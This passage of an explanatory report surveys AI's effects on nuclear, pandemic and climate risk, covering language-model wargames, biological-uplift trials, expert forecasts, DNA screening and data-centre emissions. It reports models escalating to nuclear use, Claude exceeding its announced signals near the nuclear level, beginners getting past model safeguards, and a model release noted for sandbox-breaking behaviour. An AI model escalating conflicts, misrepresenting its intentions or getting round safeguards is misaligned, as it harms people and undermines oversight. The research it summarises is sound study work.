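Governments might also automate nuclear weapons on purpose, to make their threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. Fear of retaliation wouldn't stop a computer from launching, so a leader who hands it the decision may frighten an opponent more, much as a driver in a game of chicken might by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

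Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to automated nuclear threats, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacks its forces there. In one version President Putin controls the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch the weapons automatically if it detects a NATO attack. Among 800 members of the British public, those given the automated version put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons about 12 percentage points higher. They were also less willing to defy the threat, though in a second study of about 1,060 people that effect was too uncertain to count as a finding.

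The researchers then surveyed 117 British members of parliament, who put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions but were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. The members may have been less sure of their estimate when they couldn't bargain with whoever would decide, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

The worry is that a leader who read these results might see some advantage in automation, though the advantage looks modest. Participants also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automatic system was on, whereas a real opponent might suspect a bluff.

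### Language models in simulated crises

Several research groups have put language models in charge of imaginary states to see whether they would escalate conflicts. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models in their wargames escalated, often suddenly and occasionally to the point of using nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

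In the best-known recent simulation, from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew about it.

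*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for battlefields, in 95% of the games. This fits Payne's separate results for each model, in which Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because accidents pushed choices that were already extreme to the maximum.

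Across more than 600 choices, no model ever chose any of the eight options for giving way, whether by making a concession or withdrawing, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks. Claude usually did what it had signaled when little was at stake, but once a crisis approached the nuclear level, it more often went further than it had announced.

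GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. Still, the results show how a model that passes a safety test set in a slow crisis could fail in a fast one.

Panda and Reddie, who study nuclear wargames, object to reading these games as forecasts of war. Wargames are meant to show how people think under pressure, and a game between language models is evidence about language models. They also think the escalation was unsurprising. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private discussions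 that never become training data. This explanation is plausible, though Panda and Reddie admit that nobody knows how models weigh their training data.

Their objection is right about human crises. It is less reassuring about AI advisers, because knowing what a model might recommend to a president requires evidence about models, but that evidence varies a lot depending on the test.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and each model answered every version of every question five times. The models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. They chose either nuclear use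 or nuclear threats in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That difference could reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine as well as bias.

The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

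The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an unarmed one. A launch guaranteed victory, retaliation was impossible, and the instructions didn't mention morality or civilians. When the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent then added an instruction to write all analysis in a particular language. With the prompt still in English, Claude recommended a launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese, where it raised the moral cost unprompted. Gemini Pro 3.1 also recommended launching less often in Japanese, but five other models did so nearly every time in any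 language.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much depends on the set-up.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Long game against a nuclear-armed rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | Game with a fixed end against a nuclear-armed rival | 100% of games |
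| Touchent, in English | Last move against an unarmed opponent, with no retaliation possible | 100% of runs |

None of these numbers alone measures how warlike the model is. Touchent's game rewards a launch, and Jensen and colleagues' questions give the model no opponent who fights back. None of the three studies put the same situations to human experts, so they can't show whether people would have been more restrained. The results are still a strong reason not to rely on one model's advice in a crisis, because rewording the question or asking again might reverse it. An armed force that wanted such advice would have to test its own version of the model many times, with its own instructions and data.

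### What nuclear-armed states are doing with AI

Outsiders know most about the United States, where the armed forces are replacing much of their nuclear command equipment. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who follow the subject closely, said in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon for now. They said some work continues, including on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but the Pentagon is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The New Republic examined government documents and contracts and reached the more alarming conclusion that the AI used against Iran is on its way into the nuclear arsenal.

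Both accounts could be right, because the analysts and satellites that watch a rival's conventional forces also supply much of what a US president would know in a nuclear crisis. AI used in that work can therefore influence a nuclear decision even if it is not part of the nuclear command system. Much less is public about the other eight nuclear-armed states, and Russia has never fully explained what remains of Dead Hand.

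Further tests could provide better evidence. Armed forces could use recorded sensor data to measure how often their warning crews raise false alarms or miss launches with and without AI. They could then let cleared outside experts see the results. Researchers could repeat the experiments on trust with serving officers, working in full crews under realistic time limits, and give some of them the same bad advice from a human instead of an AI. Jensen and colleagues also want experts to answer their scenarios, which would show whether the models are more aggressive than people.

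The most direct evidence would be records of real alarms that show whether AI raised them or helped officers dismiss them. Governments rarely release such records quickly; the public did not learn what Petrov had done until the 1990s.

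## Does AI make pandemics more likely?

Unlike nuclear wars, most pandemics start without a deliberate decision. AI could affect natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks in different ways.

### Animals, accidents and attackers

How often diseases cross from animals to people depends on activities like hunting, farming and clearing forests, which AI hardly changes. AI matters more once a disease has crossed to people, when doctors have to notice the outbreak, contain it and find treatments.

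The number of accidents depends on how many people handle dangerous pathogens and how carefully they work. Leaks have not been uncommon, according to a *BMJ* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Human error may even have caused the 1977 influenza pandemic. The virus was nearly identical to strains that had disappeared two decades earlier, so many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. AI could cause more accidents if it encouraged inexperienced people to attempt work they can't do safely, but it could reduce them if robots handled samples instead of people. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

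Known biological attacks have been rare and small. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Neither spread a disease that passes easily between people. States could do far more harm, and US intelligence agencies believe that several probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic fears that the most capable AI models could speed up these programmes.

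### What an attacker would need

Very few people want to start an epidemic. Someone who did would need knowledge, practical skill, materials and equipment, and would have to release the pathogen without being caught or falling ill first.

The knowledge that AI most obviously supplies may not be what stops people from starting a pandemic. In an invented example, someone has a 50% chance of acquiring the knowledge, a 5% chance of mastering the practical work, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 20% chance of releasing the pathogen successfully. The chance of managing all four is 0.1%. An AI that supplied the knowledge perfectly would only double that, to 0.2%. If the AI also raised the chance of mastering the practical work from 5% to 25%, the total would reach 1%, ten times the original. This is why so much of the dispute is about practical skill.

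*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Other biologists think that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how gained only by practising. A trial can test this by giving AI to some beginners but not others and comparing how many in each group succeed.

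### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Active Site, a US non-profit, ran the largest public trial of this kind between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus used in gene therapy. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

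Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76).

AI did help with parts of the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, a larger share of the people with AI succeeded. 69% of the people with AI kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But growing cells was the easiest of the core tasks, so doing it faster had little effect on the final result.

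The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI may therefore have given no benefit, but it probably didn't make success five times as likely, at least for beginners using those models.

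The trial also left out several of the barriers. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants didn't have to complete the whole process as one project or release anything. A real attacker would have more to do, but could also spend years doing it.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

At first the result seemed to support people who stress tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) then examined the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks, looking closely at a planning step that required no laboratory work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as completing this step correctly, because the materials they requested included the correct ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a workable plan.

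Twelve people completed the task that followed, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. The hands-on work may have been a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, and wrong advice from AI may have been a larger one. But the 29 may have been the more able participants, so 41% is probably too high for beginners in general.

Developers can correct a model's mistakes much faster than people can learn hands-on skills, which matters for any forecast. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of the serious mistakes that earlier models made and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit from AI. No research group appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, so the best evidence on practical skill is more than a year old.

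### Why AI helps beginners more on a computer

Researchers at the US company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio gave beginners computer-based questions about biology that could be misused. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered. Almost 90% of the beginners with AI reported little difficulty in getting such information despite the models' safeguards.

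One of these tests has 322 questions on why virology experiments fail. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, beginners with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The beginners scored only about half as well as the models alone, and may not have known what to ask or may have rejected good answers. Beginners had similar trouble using AI in the laboratory. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might notice such an error, but a beginner often finds out only when the experiment fails, perhaps a week later.

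The two studies also measured different things. Someone can score 60% on a written test by answering six questions out of ten correctly, but making a virus requires getting every step right. Written questions also leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that the company introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026 partly because earlier tests used pictures selected for scientific papers. Real experiments produce blurred images and contradictory results. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

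Asking people to write attack plans is a more realistic test than a quiz but a less realistic one than laboratory work. In 2023 RAND gave some teams a language model and others only the internet, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial by Amazon researchers. Participants had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Some plans made with AI contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the team confirmed a meaningful improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones.

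### What happens when experts use AI

The same help could do more for a trained biologist, who already has much of the skill that the beginners lacked and can tell when an answer makes no sense. If AI doubled everyone's chance of success, a beginner's might go from 1% to 2%, but an expert's might go from 30% to 60%, which would add 30 times as much danger. There are far fewer experts than beginners, but experts can also intend harm, as in the case of the anthrax letters.

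Developers have tested experts only on written tasks. In a 2026 trial, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a laboratory plan for making a known virus, and counted how many of 18 possible critical errors each plan contained. Any one of these errors would have made the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used the AI model Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and their plans were significantly better than those of the six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan. The model working alone averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists may not have added much.

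These groups are very small. Ten people using an earlier Anthropic model averaged 6.6 errors, and ten using an even older model averaged 5.6. The older model was probably not better, because its group had an extra day and a few unusually good or bad participants can easily shift the average in a group of ten.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Biology experts typically thought it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in fields next to their own, but none compared it to a world-leading specialist. Its plans were optimistic, some of its figures were guesses, and it backed down when challenged. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, which is further evidence that AI helps trained people more. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results for the next version, released in November. In an exercise on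 viruses that infect bacteria, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the AI. The equivalent estimate for reports made with another recent model was 8.4 days.

Anthropic concludes that its models cannot yet replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, but it has become less sure of this. When it released Claude Mythos 5, it called the judgement much less clear than before and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In a review of the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR objects that the conclusion depends heavily on human tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts. The objection is fair, and it applies to alarming results as well as reassuring ones.

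None of this shows what experts could do in a laboratory with AI. A written plan that saves two weeks of reading may make little difference if the experiments take two years, or a large difference if it prevents a year of failed attempts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, published an account by one of the Active Site trial's researchers of what a trial with experts would require. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the best-known sets of written biology questions cost, so money is not the main obstacle. But the trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Experts are also harder to recruit than students, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work itself could be dangerous. Experts might be the people AI helps most, but until someone runs such a trial,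 there will be less evidence about them than about any other group.

AI may also give people access to specialised software that designs proteins or predicts how viruses will change. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and found that many could pick suitable software for a given function about 80% of the time. The models did worse when the same choice was part of a realistic project, and most could not operate the software consistently.

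### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Trials measure what people can do, but the main evidence on how many will try is expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI passed certain tests or if governments and companies adopted safeguards.

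The institute asked about one year. The last column shows what each rate would mean if it stayed the same for 25 years.

| Situation | Median expert's yearly risk | Chance over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 7% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the test of failed experiments | 1.5% | 31% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 27% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 10% |

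The last row includes two safeguards. The strongest AI models would have to stay under their developers' control and be protected against misuse, and DNA companies would be legally required to check their customers and orders. The experts thought that together these would remove most of the added danger.

Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the forecast therefore implies a yearly risk of 1.5% for 2028.

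Later evidence suggests that this is too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists around the time of the Active Site trial, after o3 had passed the test. Their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The earlier forecasts came from different people, but the comparison suggests that forecasters gave the test less weight once AI had passed it than they had expected to. The earlier forecasters may have assumed that a model that could pass the test would also be useful in a laboratory.

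The median forecaster had expected 27% of people with AI to complete the trial's core tasks, and the median virologist 40%, but only 5.2% did. After learning this, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The median estimate of the yearly risk fell to 0.2%, or about 5% over 25 years. They expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they would put the yearly risk at 0.7%.

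In this second survey, "human-caused" explicitly includes accidents, so the estimates don't cover terrorism alone. The threshold of 100,000 deaths is also far lower than the one for a global catastrophe. COVID-19 killed about 150 times as many people in two years. These forecasts don't cover the probability that an AI-assisted epidemic becomes worse than COVID-19, which matters most for comparing it with nuclear war.

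### Earlier warnings and safer DNA orders

AI could also help defend against all three kinds of outbreak. On 31 December 2019 BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports and airline data, warned its clients about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The warning was early, though the WHO noticed local reports of the same cases that day. The WHO declared an international emergency a month later. Better software might have warned governments a few days earlier, but they would still have had to decide how to respond.

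Disease surveillance can also mislead. In the winter of 2012–13, a Google program that estimated flu levels from people's searches put the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness at about twice what US health authorities recorded. Newer methods, such as genetic sequencing of waste water, give AI better data. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Before relying on such a model, a health agency would need to know how often it misses a pathogen or raises a false alarm.

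Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against lists of dangerous sequences. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft worked with such companies to update their software to recognise dangerous proteins that AI had altered. The updated software caught about 97% of the altered proteins most likely to work. This is one of the clearest measured successes for defence, and screening also works against attackers who don't use AI. But it protects only against orders placed with companies that screen, so new US rules on DNA orders matter.

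### Vaccines and drugs still have to pass trials

Moderna finished designing its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Most of those eleven months went on testing whether the vaccine was safe and effective, and on making enough of it, so an AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved only two days.

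AI could save more time before an outbreak. It might help design vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, which companies could test and stockpile in advance. It might also pick candidates that are less likely to fail in trials. In 2020 researchers at MIT used AI to search more than 107 million molecules for new antibiotics and selected 23 to test. Eight of them worked against bacteria in the laboratory, which is a high success rate for such a search, although most promising molecules never become medicines.

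AI may also improve manufacturing. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 planned more than 36,000 experiments in a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. In six months, it helped cut the cost of making a test protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People chose the problem and set the limits, and the biggest improvement came when the team also gave the system better biological ingredients. The experiment is still good evidence that AI can speed up laboratory work when robots do the physical work and researchers provide a clear goal.

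Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria but not people. Of 285 designs, 16 worked, and some reproduced faster than the natural virus, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't, though nobody has shown that these are safe or effective in patients. The work also raises the worry that AI could write more dangerous genomes. eukaryote (2026) argues in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* that the model had trained on thousands of close relatives of the virus it was asked to write, so its designs were less original than they sounded. If so, the result is weaker evidence that AI could design new treatments or new weapons.

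AI may help defenders most by spreading rare expertise. As part of its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked teams to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three that did not, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. A country with few specialists might therefore be able to plan a reasonable response to a real emergency. But whatever lets general biologists match specialists in defence could also help them in an attack.

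### Does attack or defence gain more?

Physical work limits both attackers and defenders. The beginners with AI got stuck partly because they had to carry out experiments, and vaccine developers have to wait for trials and factories. An attacker can skip safety trials and doesn't need to supply billions of people, so advice that removes the remaining obstacles could help attackers sooner than defenders. However, defenders can work openly, with far more money and people, and they benefit from AI in every outbreak, not just deliberate ones.

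A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The earlier estimate gave a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 a 2.6% chance of starting in any year. If we assume that all of that risk is natural and that human-caused risk adds 0.3%, the total is 2.9%. If AI raised the human-caused part to 1.5%, the total would be 4.1%, and AI-assisted defence would have to prevent about 29% of these pandemics to bring it back to 2.9%. If safeguards held the human-caused part to 0.4%, preventing about 3% would be enough.

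The calculation treats every disaster as equally bad, which favours defence. If a human-caused epidemic killed ten times as many people as a natural one, defence would have to prevent about 68% of the deaths from both kinds, instead of 29%, to make up for the same rise in risk. Nobody knows whether ten is a sensible number. An attacker could make an epidemic deadlier by choosing when and where to release a virus, but might also fail to make one that spreads well.

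Safeguards look like the cheaper way to keep the balance between attackers and defenders, but they can hold back defenders too. The virus research that Anthropic refused to help with could also have led to better vaccines. The company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, because attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. In August it cut the number of blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept virology and toxicology blocked, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

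The latest public version still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model. Organisations can apply for a version with fewer restrictions, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This could favour defence, since known researchers would have better AI than anonymous users. The advantage will shrink if models that anyone can download become equally capable, and a dishonest researcher inside an approved organisation would still have access.

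For now, AI has probably raised the risk of a human-caused epidemic a little, more by helping trained people than by helping beginners, while its contribution to defence is still mostly limited to laboratory and computer research. Two measurements would do the most to change this judgement. One is how many people, including experts, can complete harmless laboratory work with and without the newest models. The other is how many days AI cuts from the time between the first sign of an outbreak and the arrival of a working vaccine in the places that need it.

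## Does AI speed up or slow down climate change?

Building and using AI can change the climate even without an attacker or a false alarm. Data centres cause emissions through the electricity they use and the materials that go into them. People can also use AI to avoid emissions, for example by heating buildings more efficiently. If AI makes economies grow faster, people will make and buy more, which usually takes more energy. Most public debate is about data centres, but their emissions are probably the smallest of these three effects over the next ten years.

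### What data centres emit

Data centres, which run streaming services and company databases as well as AI, used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's total. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that their use would double to about 1,000 TWh by 2030 and that AI would cause three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Its April projection was 950 TWh, or around 3% of global electricity (IEA, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

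Two opposing trends make AI's energy use hard to predict. The energy that AI needs for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Answering every ordinary internet search with a short AI-written text would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people now give AI much more demanding work, and making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short answer. Shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections are limiting growth for now. The IEA thinks demand could exceed its central projection after 2030, once those shortages ease.

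The source of the power matters as much as the amount. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) note in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* that a kilowatt-hour causes about 7 grams of greenhouse gas emissions in Sweden, 43 in France and 554 in Poland. Data centres would therefore emit 7 million tonnes a year if all 1,000 TWh came from a grid like Sweden's, and 554 million if it came from one like Poland's.

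Most new AI data centres are in countries that burn a lot of fossil fuel. According to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States and coal about half in China, while renewables will supply nearly 70% of data-centre electricity in the European Union. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to rise by 70% by 2030. Because data centres' electricity use would roughly double, their emissions per unit of electricity would fall by only about 15%.

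Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA (2026), and data-centre companies' contracts now cover the equivalent of almost half of the sector's electricity use. But a contract with a distant solar farm doesn't change what the local power station burns at night, so Xie and colleagues have good reason to ignore such contracts and count the emissions of the grid or generator that supplies each site.

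Researchers compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres and used public evidence, such as equipment density and cooling type, to identify those built for AI. They estimate that these sites used 57 TWh and emitted 20.4 million tonnes in 2024. They project that under current policies, AI data centres will use about 250 TWh and emit 68.7 million tonnes in 2030. If every country's grid were on course for net zero by 2050, emissions in 2030 would still reach 48.3 million tonnes.

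Gas generators at data centres could cancel much of the benefit of cleaner grids. Developers install them because a grid connection can take years. In Texas, AI data centres would emit about 17 million tonnes in 2030 if the grid stayed as it is. More wind and solar power would reduce that to 10 million, but on-site gas would raise it again to 16 million.

Xie and colleagues expect AI data centres to use about 190 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. The IEA's projection implies an increase of nearly 390 TWh from 2025. Much of the difference is probably because Xie and colleagues' inventory includes only sites with evidence of AI use and expansion plans that companies have made public, so it is likely to miss some. Neither estimate includes emissions from making chips or constructing buildings.

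Even the higher estimates of data centres' emissions are small beside the world's total. Data centres of all kinds emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, or 0.5% of the 35 billion tonnes that came from burning fuel. The IEA expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 1% of today's total. UA.News' *Data center emissions to rise by 70% by 2030* reports that by August 2026 American developers were planning about 180 gigawatts of new gas power linked to data centres. If all of it were built and ran day and night, it would emit around 600 million tonnes a year, more than the IEA expects but still less than 2% of the world's emissions from fuel.

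### Emissions that AI could help avoid

The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) estimates what existing AI tools could save if people used them widely. Software that adjusts heating and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy. Better routes and driving save 5% to 10% in transport, and a better fuel mix can save more than 2% in cement-making. Together, such tools could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. That is about 4% of today's emissions from fuel, and three to four times what the IEA expects data centres to emit, depending on how fast they grow.

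This is an estimate of potential rather than a forecast, because it assumes that factory managers, transport companies and building owners around the world adopt the tools, which takes sensors, usable data and trained staff. The IEA says that nothing now under way would ensure such adoption, and that the total effect in 2035 could be marginal. Its survey of energy companies for its 2026 report found that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier. People may also respond to a saving by consuming more, which economists call a rebound effect. For example, self-driving cars might use less fuel per kilometre but lead people to travel by car instead of by train.

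In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) reach a figure two to four times as large. They estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in power, food and road transport alone, according to the London School of Economics' announcement, *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*. They assume that a new technology follows an S-shaped curve, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. AI speeds low-carbon products along that curve by making them cheaper, more attractive or easier to obtain. It might predict wind farms' output so that grids can use more wind power, find plant proteins with a better texture, help people share cars, or identify cheaper materials for batteries.

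The IEA mostly counts emissions cuts from running today's equipment better, while Stern and colleagues also count cuts from switching to alternatives. Switching could reduce emissions much more, but it requires more steps to succeed. A cement company can install software and measure the fuel it saves. For AI to cut emissions from cattle, researchers have to discover a better protein, companies have to sell it at a competitive price, and millions of people have to choose it over meat. Stern and colleagues also include other greenhouse gases, such as methane from cattle, while the IEA's estimate covers only carbon dioxide.

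The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025) estimates that AI's own emissions will be 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year by 2035. Even with the highest estimate of emissions and the lowest estimate of savings, AI would still cut emissions by a net 1.6 billion tonnes a year. But Stern and colleagues deliberately leave out rebound effects, faster economic growth and the use of AI in high-emission industries. Oil and gas companies already use AI to find new deposits and to produce more from existing ones. An estimate that includes better wind forecasts but leaves out easier oil exploration will be skewed in AI's favour.

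Much of the research has the same bias. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects. Of these, 82% were positive about AI, but only 11% examined effects on the wider economy and people's behaviour. Of the studies of particular applications, which researchers often design to help the environment, 92% were positive, compared with 53% of those that looked at wider effects.

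Research into clean energy could matter more than any of the savings the IEA counts. The IEA estimates that almost half of the cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. Google DeepMind's program GNoME has proposed more than two million crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had previously identified, and some might be useful in batteries or solar cells. But these structures are theoretical, and AI shortens only the first step. Chemists still have to make the materials, engineers have to find out whether they last, and companies have to produce them cheaply.

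### What faster growth would do

The IEA's 2026 report also estimates that if AI made economies grow faster, world energy demand would be 1% to 4% higher in 2035 than without the extra growth. The increase is small because most of the growth would be in rich countries and in office-based services, which need relatively little energy for each extra dollar of output. The agency thinks the same economy could use AI to save about 3% of its final energy use if people overcame the barriers to adoption. That saving falls within the range of the estimated increase, so the IEA's figures don't show whether AI would raise or lower energy use overall.

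Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, reach a firmer and less welcome answer. They use an integrated assessment model, which joins the economy, emissions and the climate in one set of equations. Theirs is a version of DICE, one of the best-known models of this kind, with AI added as a separate industry. AI raises productivity and lets machines do a larger share of the work. Carbon dioxide emissions in any year are then:

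emissions = (1 − *μ*) × (1 − *Ω*) × (*σ*₁ × *K* + *σ*₂ × *K*(AI))

Here *K* is the value of ordinary machines and buildings, *K*(AI) is the value of AI equipment, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are their respective emissions per dollar. *Ω* is the share of emissions that people avoid by using AI, and *μ* is the share that climate policy removes. The three effects enter the equation separately, because data centres add to *K*(AI), AI tools raise *Ω*, and economic growth increases *K*.

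Ye and colleagues set *Ω* so that AI avoids 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035, about twice the IEA's figure. They ran the model for two futures, one in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and one in which it starts a new industrial revolution. In both, climate policy stays weak, with an average carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises by 2.5% a year.

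| In 2100 | Without extra AI | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in income per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
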